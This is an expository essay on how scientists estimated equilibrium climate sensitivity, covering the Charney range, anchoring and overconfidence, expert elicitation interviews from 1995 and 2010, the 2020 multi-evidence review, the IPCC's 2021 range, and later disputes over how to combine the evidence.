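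Large errors are also more common than a bell curve implies. If the reported standard deviations were right, about 5% of results would be off by more than two standard deviations. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) uses historical data to put the share at roughly 25% for physical and environmental measurements and almost 50% for forecasts of population and energy use. Weather forecasters do much better because they make many similar forecasts and quickly find out whether they were right, which people who estimate climate sensitivity don't get to do.

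This record makes it likely that a small panel with five model runs would give too narrow a range. Whether Charney's panel did so depends on the probability it had in mind, which it never stated. If its "probable error" meant even odds, then on a bell curve its range with 66% probability would have been about 0.9 to 5.1°C. The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C that the IPCC called likely in 2001 would then have been almost 30% narrower, and the IPCC would have been claiming more knowledge than the panel had. On this reading, the panel was fairly modest about what it knew, although Dessler is still right that the unchanged figures hid progress.

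Now suppose the panel was 95% sure that the true value was in its range. Its 66% range would then have been about 2.3 to 3.7°C, slightly narrower than the likely range that the IPCC published in 2021. Nine people with five model runs are very unlikely to have known as much about climate sensitivity in 1979 as the IPCC did 42 years later. If the panel meant 95%, it was badly overconfident, though also lucky, since the current best estimate is exactly in the middle of the range it gave.

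Later studies were overconfident in a more ordinary way. Several groups tried to narrow the range by selecting the climate models that best matched some observation, but Hausfather describes how their answers conflicted. In 2014 Sherwood and colleagues judged models by their clouds and got 3 to 4.8°C. In 2018 Peter Cox and colleagues judged them by how much temperatures vary and got 2.2 to 3.4°C. Each range is less than 2°C wide, but they overlap only between 3 and 3.4°C. An assessor who took both studies seriously would need a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.8°C, which is nearly as wide as Charney's.

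### What could separate the explanations

The best evidence about anchoring would be the assessors' own notes, showing whether they worked out a new range and then went back to the old one. Without those, the best evidence is cases in which a committee published a different range from the one its stated method produced. The clearest is the 1990 report, in which the IPCC relied mainly on models but published a range that was lower than theirs at both ends. The 1982 panel also began from the old range and asked whether anything new justified a substantial change, which favours the existing figure. But the IPCC moved the lower limit in 2007 and again in 2013, each time in response to new evidence, so scientists were willing to change the range, though slowly. The social explanation is strongest for the years before 2001, the period that van der Sluijs and colleagues studied.

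Physicists have also converged on a familiar number. Between 1935 and 1941, experimenters agreed closely on a speed of light that was 17 kilometres per second too low, which *Escape from Zanzibar* discusses as an example of the "bandwagon effect". They were measuring a constant of nature with good instruments, and no government had a stake in the result. This history therefore supports both Dessler's suspicion of narrow error margins and the idea that scientists tend to stay near the accepted value, which can make their ranges too narrow.

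Roe and Baker were right about the next report, since the 2013 range had the same top as the 2007 one and was a little wider. But the narrower 2021 range went against their broader conclusion. Staff at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, in *The newest IPCC report*, called it a breakthrough after decades of hearing that nobody could reduce the uncertainty. Not everyone accepts the new range, and *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (2025) continues a dispute over the 2020 review that the IPCC largely followed. If the narrowing is sound, the feedback formula did not prevent scientists from reducing the uncertainty.

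Charney's likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C corresponds to values of f from 0.20 to 0.73, and the 2021 likely range of 2.5 to 4°C corresponds to values from 0.52 to 0.70. Scientists had therefore ruled out a wide band of weak feedbacks but only a thin band of strong ones. Roe and Baker were right that strong feedbacks would be hard to exclude. Their formula cannot explain why the lower limit was still 1.5°C in 2013, except to the extent that rounding may have hidden small changes in it.

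Dessler's explanation is the hardest to test, because it depends on what scientists in 1979 should have believed. Asking today's experts to judge the old evidence would not help much, since they know what came later. Still, his explanation seems the best for the period as a whole, because it shows how knowledge could grow while the range stayed the same, and it fits both the record of physical constants and the thin evidence that Charney's panel had. It does not explain why report after report gave exactly the same figures, since two kinds of learning would be unlikely to cancel to the nearest half degree each time. The habit of keeping an agreed number explains that more naturally.

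Surveys of scientists could help measure how strong that habit was, but only if they are designed to do so. *Climate Science Survey. Questions and Responses*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, asked for estimates of climate sensitivity, and most groups of respondents gave ranges very close to the IPCC's 1.5 to 4.5°C. They may have been repeating a familiar range, or they may have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. To tell which, an interviewer would have to question experts separately and ask each for a full set of probabilities and the reasons behind them.

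## What did climate scientists say when they were questioned one at a time?

Granger Morgan, of Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists separately for *Subjective judgments by climate experts* (1995), asking each for a probability distribution for ECS. In 2010 they published a second study, with Kirsten Zickfeld and David Frame, based on interviews with 14 scientists. At the time of the first study, the IPCC gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C with no stated probability. By the second, it gave a range of 2 to 4.5°C and labeled it "likely".

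### Starting from the extremes

Morgan later led the writing of the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), which explains how and why researchers run such interviews. Preparation typically takes many months. Researchers start with more questions than any expert would have the patience to answer, then cut the list and test the wording until it is clear. Most of the detailed climate studies used long face-to-face interviews, usually in the expert's office, where the expert could look things up. A few experts asked colleagues to run an analysis.

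The interviewer first explains the purpose of the study. In most studies, the researchers publish the participants' names but not who gave which answer. Keeping the answers anonymous matters most for extreme values, which an expert might hesitate to defend in front of colleagues.

Next, the interviewer and the expert agree on exactly what quantity they are discussing. If one scientist counts the slow melting of ice sheets as part of climate sensitivity and another leaves it out, they are estimating different quantities. The guide reports that in past studies, confusion about the question sometimes mattered at least as much as the method used to get probabilities from the experts.

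The interviewer then asks for the lowest and highest possible values before asking for a best estimate. People who start from a best estimate tend to adjust too little from it, so their ranges are too narrow.

After the expert gives the limits, the interviewer challenges them. If the upper limit is 5°C, the interviewer might pick a slightly higher figure, such as 6°C, or cite a published result that conflicts with the limit, and ask whether the expert can explain how the true value could be that high. If the expert can, they consider raising the limit. Experts sometimes give much wider ranges when an interviewer reminds them to allow for surprises, even if the original question already asked for every possible value.

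The U.S. Climate Change Science Program says this kind of challenge can be quite effective against overconfidence. Some interviewers instead have experts practise on encyclopedia questions to show them how often people's ranges miss the right answer, but this seems to do little good.

The interviewer fills in the middle only after that. One way is to ask for the probability that the true value is below each of several temperatures, then draw a curve through the answers. One expert's curve in 1995 gave a 4% chance that ECS was below 1.5°C, 32% below 2.5°C, 68% below 3.5°C, 90% below 4.5°C and 100% below 6°C. Subtracting one figure from another gives the probability of the interval between the two temperatures, so this expert saw a 58% chance that ECS was between 2.5 and 4.5°C. Interviewers often ask for some of the information in two ways to check that the answers agree.

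Starting from the extremes keeps an expert's first guess from becoming an anchor, but it cannot make the expert forget a published range. By 1995, climate scientists had known the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for 16 years. The challenge also pushes experts only toward wider ranges, which can correct a range that is too narrow but may stretch one that was already wide enough.

### The answers in 1995

*Hierarchical fusion of expert opinion in the Transferable Belief Model* (Ha-Duong, 2008) used the 1995 interviews to test ways of combining opinions and printed each expert's probabilities. The table shows the total probability each expert gave to values below, inside and above the IPCC's range, starting with the expert who gave the range the highest probability. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

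| Expert | Below 1.5°C | 1.5–4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 14 | 4% | 86% | 10% |
| 10 | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| 1 | 13% | 84% | 3% |
| 11 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| 12 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 7 | 9% | 76% | 15% |
| 8 | 13% | 72% | 14% |
| 13 | 38% | 63% | 0% |
| 15 | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| 9 | 23% | 60% | 18% |
| 3 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| 6 | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| 4 | 23% | 53% | 24% |
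| 2 | 30% | 43% | 28% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the experts gave the IPCC's range a probability of 65%, almost exactly the 66% required for "likely," the label the IPCC gave the range in 2001. But only eight of the 16 experts gave it a high enough probability to call it likely, and one of those eight could have called it very likely. The other eight gave it 63% or less.

The published range also didn't show which end the experts doubted more. On average, they gave a 23% chance that climate sensitivity was below 1.5°C and an 11% chance that it was above 4.5°C. Eight experts put the chance of a value below the range at more than 17%, and only four did so for a value above it. A government worried about the worst outcomes would have wanted to know that Expert 2 put the chance of more than 4.5°C at 28%, while Experts 10 and 13 put it at zero.

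Expert 5 disagreed with the range entirely, placing all the probability between 0 and 1.5°C. A panel that writes a joint report has to persuade such a person, outvote them or leave them out, and a reader of the final range cannot tell which happened. The interviews recorded Expert 5's estimate alongside the others.

Experts 2, 3 and 6 gave a 10 to 14% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cool the planet. The simple feedback formula, 1.2 / (1 − f), rules this out for a stable climate, because strong negative feedbacks bring the warming closer to zero but never below it. These experts may have been allowing for changes the formula leaves out, or the interviewers may have pushed them further than they could justify.

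The interviews also offer some evidence on whether scientists were anchored to the familiar range. Four experts gave a median of exactly 2.5°C, the IPCC's best estimate at the time. Morgan and Keith also asked about the difference in temperature between the poles and the equator, a closely related quantity that scientists had discussed much less. Apart from Expert 5, the scientists seemed to agree broadly on climate sensitivity. They disagreed far more about the temperature difference, including over whether it would grow or shrink. Anchoring would produce this pattern, since the temperature difference had no well-known official range. But that difference may simply be harder to predict, because it depends on how warming varies by region.

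Finally, Morgan and Keith asked how further research might change each expert's uncertainty. This question is unusual because it requires experts to imagine evidence that doesn't exist yet. Their answers included the possibility that uncertainty would grow, which can happen when research uncovers complications nobody had considered. Morgan and Keith concluded that research was unlikely to reduce uncertainty dramatically within a few decades.

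### The answers in 2010

Research over the next decade did produce wider ranges. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program describes two examples. In 2001 Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger combined 80,000 runs of a simple model with the temperature record and got a 90% range of 1 to 9.2°C. In 2005 David Stainforth and colleagues used volunteers' home computers to run 2,578 simulations with different versions of one climate model. Versions that seemed as realistic as other leading models had sensitivities from less than 2°C to more than 11°C.

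The second set of interviews came after these results. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories of radiative forcing* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan, Frame and Keith asked 14 leading climate scientists about ECS and about warming under three scenarios in which forcing stabilized at different levels. Even for a moderate rise in forcing by 2050, the experts' middle estimates of warming since 2000 ran from 0.8 to 1.8°C, and some experts' central 50% ranges did not overlap. Every expert named clouds as the largest source of uncertainty about future temperatures.

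On the highest path, forcing reached 7 watts per square metre in 2200, nearly twice the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. Thirteen of the 14 scientists thought there was at least an even chance that this would push the climate into a fundamentally different state or make such a change inevitable.

Ten of the 14 experts gave more than a 17% chance that ECS was above 4.5°C, compared with four of the 16 in 1995. Zickfeld and colleagues chose 17% because the IPCC's "likely" range can leave up to 34% of the probability outside it, or 17% at each end if split equally. By that standard, most of the experts thought high values were more probable than the IPCC did.

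However, the IPCC never said that the probability outside its range was split equally between higher and lower values. An expert who gave 20% to values above 4.5°C and 5% to values below 2°C would still have had 75% inside the range and could have called it likely. The experts' answers were therefore compatible with the published range and with the IPCC's 2007 warning about higher values, but readers could not have learned from either that most of the experts gave so much probability to values above 4.5°C.

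Interviews about aerosols give a clearer case of a panel that sounded surer than individual scientists. In 2005, Morgan and colleagues asked 24 specialists how strongly these particles affect the planet's energy balance. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program compared their answers with the 90% range from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which it made too wide by adding the outer limits for two separate effects. Even so, 13 of the 24 gave more than a 5% chance of stronger cooling than that range allowed, and seven gave more than a 5% chance of a value beyond the other end. Stronger aerosol cooling points to a higher ECS, so the panel's narrow range could also make a high ECS look less likely than these specialists would have judged it.

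Most of the experts in 2010 expected 20 more years of research to reduce their uncertainty only modestly.

### How the answers look now

If the 2021 assessment by Forster and colleagues is about right, the experts questioned in 1995 gave too much weight to low values. On average, they put a 51% probability on values below 2.5°C, the bottom of the assessment's likely range. Many of those questioned in 2010 gave too much weight to high values, since the likely range ends at 4°C and the very likely range at 5°C.

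The 1995 experts gave an average probability of 24% to ECS being between 2.5 and 3.5°C. Someone who knew only the old range could have given that range a probability of two-thirds, spread it evenly, and put 22% in the same interval. If ECS is 3°C, the current best estimate, then the experts' estimates were hardly more accurate than the range Charney's panel had produced in five days. The interviews were far more useful for finding out how sure individual scientists were and where they disagreed.

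Comparing the answers with the 2021 range is a poor test of the experts' judgment, because an expert could have judged the evidence of 1995 perfectly and still have been far from that range. An expert who gave a 24% chance of more than 4.5°C was not wrong just because ECS turned out lower. With hundreds of forecasts about different quantities, we could check whether events given a 24% chance happened about 24% of the time. But this is one quantity, and the 16 experts had read many of the same papers, so their answers amount to little more than a single trial. The 2021 range is also an estimate, made by another panel with much better evidence, and some researchers still dispute it.

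Expert 5 is the exception, because later evidence can contradict an estimate that gives no chance to anything above 1.5°C. That estimate was almost certainly wrong.

The forecasts about research also look too pessimistic. The IPCC's likely range shrank by 40% between 2007 and 2021, from 2.5°C wide to 1.5°C. The 20 years that the 2010 experts considered have not ended yet. But those experts were predicting their own uncertainty, which may not have shrunk as much as the IPCC's range. A fair check would require interviewing the same people again.

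### Small groups chosen by hand

Groups of 16 and 14 people are small, but an expert elicitation does not need a random sample as an opinion poll does, according to a guide from the U.S. Climate Change Science Program. A poll estimates what a population thinks, whereas the value of ECS does not depend on how many scientists believe in it, and a lone dissenter can be right. Researchers should therefore look for experts from every relevant discipline and school of thought. Morgan led the guide and Keith contributed to it, so they were defending their own method.

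Their reply is sound if the purpose is to find out which views exist and how experts support them, but it doesn't justify turning "ten of the 14" into "71% of climate scientists". Surveys can reach many more people. For *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked 211 IPCC authors how likely they thought various climate outcomes were. But in a large survey it is much harder to notice that someone has misunderstood a question, or to press each person to explain a surprising answer.

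The choice of experts is a more serious problem. The 1995 group was entirely American, and somebody had to decide which scientists counted as leading and which schools of thought to include. Leaving out Expert 5 alone would have lowered the average probability of a climate sensitivity below 1.5°C from 23% to 18%, and raised the average probability of one inside the IPCC's range from 65% to 70%. This is one reason the guide often advises against combining the estimates of experts who disagree strongly. It recommends working out what each view implies for the decision, because a large disagreement sometimes makes little difference to what a government should do.

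Experts may also shade their answers to fit their politics, their funding or their public statements. Morgan and his co-authors report that nearly all the experts they have dealt with tried to give their best judgment, and that participants knew they might have to defend their answers to colleagues. They concede that bias is still possible. Their impression deserves some weight, but an interviewer cannot easily tell an honest outlier from someone protecting a public position.

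In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues question the method's assumption that probabilities can express what an expert knows. A scientist with no good basis for choosing between probabilities of 5% and 25% still has to draw a probability curve, and it looks as definite as anyone else's. The guide usually advises against asking experts how unsure they are of their own probabilities, because a probability already expresses uncertainty and there is no "true" probability for the expert to get wrong.

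They make an exception for events that either happen or don't. Suppose two people both give an event a 30% chance, but one knows the science well and the other knows little. New evidence should usually change the second person's estimate more, but the 30% figure alone doesn't show that difference. The exception applies to AI catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't.

In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating interviews as a cheap substitute for research. The interviews of 1995 and 2010 revealed doubts that the official range did not show, but researchers needed better evidence about clouds, past climates and the warming already under way to settle whether those doubts were justified.

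## What narrowed the range in 2020 and 2021?

In March 2015 more than 30 climate scientists met for five days at Ringberg Castle in Germany to look for gaps in their understanding of climate sensitivity. They included Nic Lewis, who later criticized the outcome, and Andrew Dessler (Stevens, Abe-Ouchi and colleagues, 2015, *Ringberg15*). The workshop led to the 2020 review that the IPCC largely followed. Sherwood, the review's lead author, and Forest attribute the narrower range partly to new evidence and partly to a new way of using it.

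### What would have to be true

In 2016 Bjorn Stevens, Steven Sherwood, Sandrine Bony and Mark Webb proposed starting from the extreme values. A researcher takes an ECS below 1.5°C or above 4.5°C, writes down everything that would have to be true for that value to be right, and checks each condition against the evidence. *Assembling the climate story*, a review of similar methods, calls this reasoning by refutation. The method resembles the challenge in an expert interview, but Stevens and his co-authors also tested the explanations, so it could narrow the range.

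*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) examined the conditions required for both extremes. The table lists the main ones. For either extreme value to be correct, all the conditions in its column must hold.

| Evidence | For an ECS of 1.5°C or less | For an ECS above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds and other processes | Changes in clouds offset some of the warming, contrary to satellite data and detailed simulations | Changes in clouds amplify warming more than those studies suggest |
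| Warming since the 1800s | Aerosols have hardly cooled the planet, or ocean warming will be much more uneven than expected | Aerosols have cooled it about as much as is plausible, or uneven ocean warming has held back a lot of warming so far |
| Past climates | The last ice age was less cold, and a warm period 3 million years ago less warm, than the evidence suggests, or feedbacks differ greatly between climates | Ice sheets and dust cooled the ice-age Earth much less than expected, or feedbacks are much weaker in cold climates |

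Someone who believes ECS is 1.5°C therefore has to find a flaw in the cloud studies and also explain why the world has already warmed by about 1°C and why it was roughly 5°C colder in the last ice age.

Sherwood and colleagues found the case against very high values weaker, mainly because of the pattern effect. In recent decades the warm parts of the tropical Pacific have warmed more than the cool parts. This pattern tends to make clouds reflect more sunlight, which slows global warming. If the pattern fades, warming could speed up, so the temperature record to date cannot rule out a high sensitivity. The pattern also helps explain why that record produced the low estimates that led the IPCC to lower its range in 2013.

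### Multiplying the evidence

The review then turned these arguments into probabilities with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability using evidence. For each possible value of ECS, the rule multiplies the prior, which is the value's probability before the evidence, by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that value were true. The products, scaled to add up to 100%, are the new probabilities, called the posterior.

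Suppose ECS can only be 2, 3 or 5°C, and all three are equally probable at first. The likelihoods in this table are invented.

| | 2°C | 3°C | 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Recent warming | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Past climates | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All three multiplied | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| **Posterior** | **11%** | **81%** | **8%** |
| Clouds and past climates only | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
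| **Posterior** | **22%** | **65%** | **13%** |

Any one of these lines of evidence would put the probability of 3°C at only about 50%. Together they raise it to 81%, because 2°C and 5°C fit each of them somewhat badly. But if the studies of recent warming relied on the same faulty cloud model as the studies of clouds, their result would only repeat the cloud result. Dropping it lowers the probability of 3°C to 65% and doubles that of 2°C, so someone who missed the overlap would be far too confident in 3°C.

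Sherwood and colleagues illustrate the point with a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2°C. A second reading from a different kind of instrument, equally accurate, cuts the combined error to 1.4°C. A second reading from the same thermometer adds nothing, since it will probably be wrong by the same amount. If the second reading comes from another thermometer by the same manufacturer, the improvement depends on how far the two thermometers' errors share a cause.

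The reviewers therefore looked for errors that could bias several lines of evidence in the same direction. One possible error was anchoring. Climate modellers know how much the world has warmed, and may have discarded reasonable models for not matching that warming or for having an ECS outside the accepted range. If so, agreement between models and the temperature record would be weak evidence that the models are right. The reviewers tried to avoid this by estimating feedbacks from satellite observations and detailed cloud simulations, without using the models' own ECS values as evidence.

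Some shared errors cancel out. Underestimating aerosol cooling makes ECS look too low in the recent temperature record. But the ice-age atmosphere was much dustier, so underestimating the cooling from dust would make ECS look too high in the ice-age evidence.

The pattern of ocean warming was a more serious concern. If carbon dioxide itself causes the uneven warming, and climate models miss this, then the cloud studies and the temperature record both give estimates that are too high. Sherwood and colleagues tested the effect of this shared error using only those two lines of evidence. The 90% range widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, because each line also had larger errors of its own. This is reassuring about the shared error they had identified, but one that nobody had thought of could matter more.

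### The 2020 calculation

Each line of evidence gave an estimate of λ, which Charney's simple equation turns into ECS.

For the evidence on processes, the reviewers added up six feedbacks and got a λ of 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That corresponds to an ECS of about 3.1°C, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2.3–4.7°C.

The temperature record was harder to interpret. Marvel and Webb (2025) later reworked the same data in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*. They found a most likely λ of 1.53 if the pattern effect is ignored, which gives an ECS of 2.6°C. With the review's allowance for the pattern effect, λ fell to 1.0 and ECS rose to 4°C. This single correction moves the estimate across most of the final range.

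The reviewers estimated that the Earth was 5°C colder during the last ice age, under a forcing of about −8.4 watts per square metre. Dividing the forcing by the temperature change gives a λ of 1.7 and an ECS of 2.4°C. The reviewers also allowed for weaker amplification of temperature changes in a cold climate, and their central allowance raises the ECS estimate to about 2.8°C. Evidence from the warm period 3 million years ago pointed to an ECS of about 3.2°C. Together, the evidence from past climates suggested that ECS was likely between 1.5 and 5°C, a wider range than Charney's.

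Combining all the evidence gave a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C, with a median of 3.1°C. These figures are for a quantity closely related to ECS, estimated from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. For ECS itself, the range was 2.6–4.1°C. Sherwood and colleagues then changed their assumptions to see how much the results changed.

| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
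| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Without the temperature record | 2.3–3.7°C | 2.0–4.6°C |
| Without past warm periods | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.2–5.1°C |
| Without past cold periods | 2.6–4.1°C | 2.3–5.1°C |
| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6°C | 2.2–6.4°C |
| Without evidence on processes | 2.4–4.1°C | 2.0–5.2°C |
| Different prior | 2.8–4.5°C | 2.4–5.7°C |
| Different prior, without evidence on processes | 2.8–5.2°C | 2.3–6.9°C |

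Removing one kind of evidence usually moved the 66% range by only a few tenths of a degree, but changing the prior raised its upper end by 0.6°C. The main calculation started by treating every strength of feedback as equally likely, while the alternative treated every sensitivity up to 20°C as equally likely. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, who had criticised the second kind of prior, helped write the review.

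The reviewers had a good argument for their choice, because making all sensitivities equally likely in this calculation requires assuming that the feedbacks tend to cancel one another. Someone who assumed this and then learned that melting ice amplifies warming more than expected would have to conclude that clouds probably amplify it less, even without new evidence about clouds. The reviewers still kept the alternative in their overall assessment, and concluded that the 66% range lies within 2.3–4.5°C under all the assumptions they found plausible.

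That wider band has the same upper limit as Charney's. Nearly all the progress was at the lower end, as one might expect from Roe and Baker's formula. In Carbon Brief's *Why low end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out*, the reviewers put the chance of an ECS below 2°C at less than 5% and the chance of one above 4.5°C at 6–18%.

The calculation also supports Dessler's suspicion that the published range had become too wide. It gave the old range of 1.5–4.5°C a probability of 93%, and at least 82% under every plausible alternative. The IPCC's 2013 label of "likely" was correct, but the evidence could have supported a much stronger label, or a narrower range with the same label.

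The mathematics dated back at least to 2006, when Annan and Hargreaves combined the temperature record with evidence from past climates. Since then, scientists had learned enough about clouds to treat the physics of feedbacks as evidence in its own right, and had found out why the temperature record had given such low estimates. Specialists in modern climate had also become more willing to trust evidence from past climates, which Sherwood and Forest consider an advance in itself. The reviewers themselves say the range narrowed mainly because researchers were now ready to combine the evidence in this way.

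### What the IPCC took from it

The IPCC could not easily have done this work itself because, as Sherwood and Forest point out, its rules let its authors review published research but not carry out new research. In 2013 the authors had no published calculation that combined all the main kinds of evidence, but by 2021 they had the review.

Piers Forster, who led the IPCC chapter on climate sensitivity, had worked on the review, as had three of the chapter's other 11 lead authors. They knew the evidence well, but their agreement with the review should not count as separate confirmation of it.

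According to Marvel and Webb, the IPCC based its confidence on how well each line of evidence supported the range, rather than simply copying the 2020 review's result. It had only medium confidence in the upper end, largely because the lines did not all support the same limit. The 2020 review didn't require them to. If one study shows that ECS is above 3°C and another shows that it is below 4°C, together they place it between 3 and 4°C, even though their individual ranges differ. The review's logic is better on this point if both studies are sound, but the IPCC's caution protects readers in case one is flawed.

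*The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* reports that both assessments drew their strongest evidence against a high ECS from past climates, but that the IPCC relied on emergent constraints. To derive these, researchers run many climate models, look for a relationship between each model's ECS and the past temperatures it simulates, and use the actual past temperatures to judge which values of ECS are realistic.

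Sherwood and colleagues reported that the models' own sensitivities ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C in the previous generation and from 1.8 to 5.6°C in the new one. Partly because the new spread was much wider than the official range, the IPCC separated its temperature projections from those sensitivities and described many effects of climate change by the amount of warming at which they would occur.

### Challenges from both directions

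In 2022 Lewis repeated the 2020 review's calculation with his own changes and got a lower and narrower range. He said the review contained errors, but Sherwood and Forest replied that these were mostly differences of opinion about method and had little effect on the answer. They attributed his lower result instead to his decisions to reject the possibility of a large pattern effect and to reduce the estimate of how much aerosols had cooled the planet.

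Sherwood was defending his own work, but several later studies support a large pattern effect. Lewis still has a point about its size, because Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the review, acknowledge that the review took its estimate from the data set that gives the largest effect. The estimate may therefore be too high and too certain.

Estimates of climate sensitivity based on the last ice age have also fallen. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) applied the pattern effect to that period, when temperatures changed in a different geographical pattern from the one scientists expect under rising carbon dioxide.

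James Hansen, whose model supplied the upper end of Charney's range, thinks ECS is much higher. In *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide* (2013), Hansen, Sato and colleagues used the ice ages to estimate it at 3°C, give or take 1°C. By 2025 Hansen was arguing for 4.5°C, based on changes in how much sunlight the Earth reflects, as Boardman, Clarke and colleagues describe in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (2026). They also cite a 2024 study by Ragnhild Skeie and colleagues that used the modern record, allowed for the pattern effect and estimated ECS at 2.2°C, with a 90% range of 1.6–3.0°C.

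Much of the recent dispute concerns the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving from the sun and the energy leaving. Satellite measurements since 2000 show it growing. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared these measurements with climate models. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), a statement from the Norwegian institute behind the study, reports that models with low sensitivities did not match the measurements. Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* puts the threshold for low sensitivity at 2.5°C, the bottom of the IPCC's likely range.

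More sensitive models also have trouble matching the growth in Earth's energy imbalance. In a study that Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* covered in 2026, 15 leading models underestimated it. If all the models are missing something, the fact that less sensitive ones do worst may be only weak evidence for a higher ECS.

*Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) found a less serious mismatch. Many models gain or lose energy because of faults in their code or design, by as much as 4 watts per square metre, several times the real imbalance. Once this was corrected for, every yearly measurement fell within the range of the models. The models still tended to underestimate the upward trend, though the difference was just within the margin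 of error. Models with an ECS of 3–5°C came closest to the observed imbalance.

The record heat of 2023 and 2024 changed estimates only slightly. Boardman and colleagues compared the warming since about 1980 in 31 models with the warming observed up to 2024 to estimate TCR, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled. Their estimate was 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28–2.33°C, which is slightly higher than they found with data up to 2019 and almost the same as the IPCC's estimate.

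In early 2024, Sherwood and Forest saw no agreement among credible studies that estimates of ECS should move up or down, and later papers have not settled the question. The energy imbalance makes low values look less likely, while the new work on the last ice age weakens the case for high ones. One reason to believe the IPCC's likely range of 2.5–4°C is that its critics on each side usually give great weight to one kind of evidence and have to explain away the others. The range also lies between Hansen's estimate and Skeie's, but that alone is no reason to believe it.

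### Doubts that error margins leave out

Many papers since 2020 have reported narrower ranges. Sherwood and Forest are not convinced, because these papers do not account for structural uncertainty, the possibility that the model or method used to interpret the evidence is wrong.

Suppose a researcher calculates ECS from the last ice age on the assumption that feedbacks were the same then as now. The published error margin will include uncertainty about how cold it was and how strong the forcing was, but not about whether the assumption is right. A second researcher who assumes that feedbacks were weaker will publish a different range, perhaps just as narrow. Sherwood and Forest report that studies using essentially the same evidence have produced ranges that barely overlap. More measurements will not fix this, because they shrink each margin without affecting the assumption behind it.

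They recommend averaging the results of all the methods that nobody has good grounds to reject, then widening the range further in case those methods share a fault. By this standard, they find that every recent study they reviewed that calculated probabilities was too confident, including some that agree with the 2020 review. For example, a 2021 study by Paulo Ceppi and Peer Nowack found almost the same effect from clouds as the review but gave a narrower range for it.

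This reflects a disagreement about what a probability is. Some researchers treat it as the output of a calculation with stated assumptions. Sherwood and Forest think it should be what a scientist really expects and would bet a lot of money on, which means considering whether the assumptions are wrong. Governments need the second kind, since they will face the actual climate whether or not the assumptions hold.

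The 2020 review only partly met its authors' standard. They tried different priors and left out different kinds of evidence, but they presented the results as separate tests instead of combining them into one range that included the doubt about which assumptions were best.

### Marvel and Webb's proposal

Kate Marvel and Mark Webb argue that analysts can't avoid making personal choices about which evidence to use, which model to interpret it with, and which priors to start from. Analysts writing assessments have usually made these choices in discussions that readers never see.

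Estimates of the cooling in the last ice age show how much the choice of evidence can matter. The review put the cooling at 5°C, with a 95% range of 3–7°C. Jessica Tierney and colleagues, also in 2020, put it at 6.1°C, with a range of only 5.7–6.5°C. They also estimated a different forcing. Marvel and Webb applied the same simple model and the same prior to both sets of figures, and got a 90% range for ECS of 1.2–3.7°C from the review's and 2.6–4.7°C from those of Tierney's group.

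For disagreements of this kind, Marvel and Webb recommend a random-effects meta-analysis, a method medical researchers use to combine trials, which allows for differences between studies beyond chance. When they assumed that all the published studies measured exactly the same thing and differed only through random error, they got a cooling of 4.5–4.8°C. When they let the studies differ in other ways too, the same papers gave a range of 4.8–5.9°C, which meets the first range only at 4.8°C. The first range is much narrower only because its assumption rules out most of the reasons why studies disagree.

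A harder problem arises when two kinds of evidence conflict. Suppose the temperature record points to an ECS of 2°C and past climates point to 4°C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Multiplying the two bell curves gives 3°C with a standard deviation of 0.35°C. That is more precise than either estimate, and just as precise as if both had pointed to 3°C. Yet most people would take such a conflict as a sign that something was wrong. Marvel and Webb call this the "Twin Peaks" problem, and note that with some kinds of evidence the result gets narrower as the conflict grows.

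Marvel and Webb examined whether both kinds of evidence measure the same quantity by comparing a model in which feedbacks stay the same in every climate with one in which they differ in an ice age. With the review's figures, the evidence favoured the second model by 1.33 to 1, so someone who began with even odds would give it a 57% chance of being the better model. With the figures from Tierney's group, that chance was 48%. The evidence hardly separates the models, so it makes sense to keep both. Marvel and Webb recommend that the organisers of an assessment agree on one model if they can. Otherwise, they recommend that the organisers list the candidates, say in advance how plausible they find each, and average the results, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence better.

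The experts would mainly supply priors for quantities such as λ. The organisers would update each expert's priors with the same evidence and then average the results, giving more weight to experts whose priors had made the evidence more probable.

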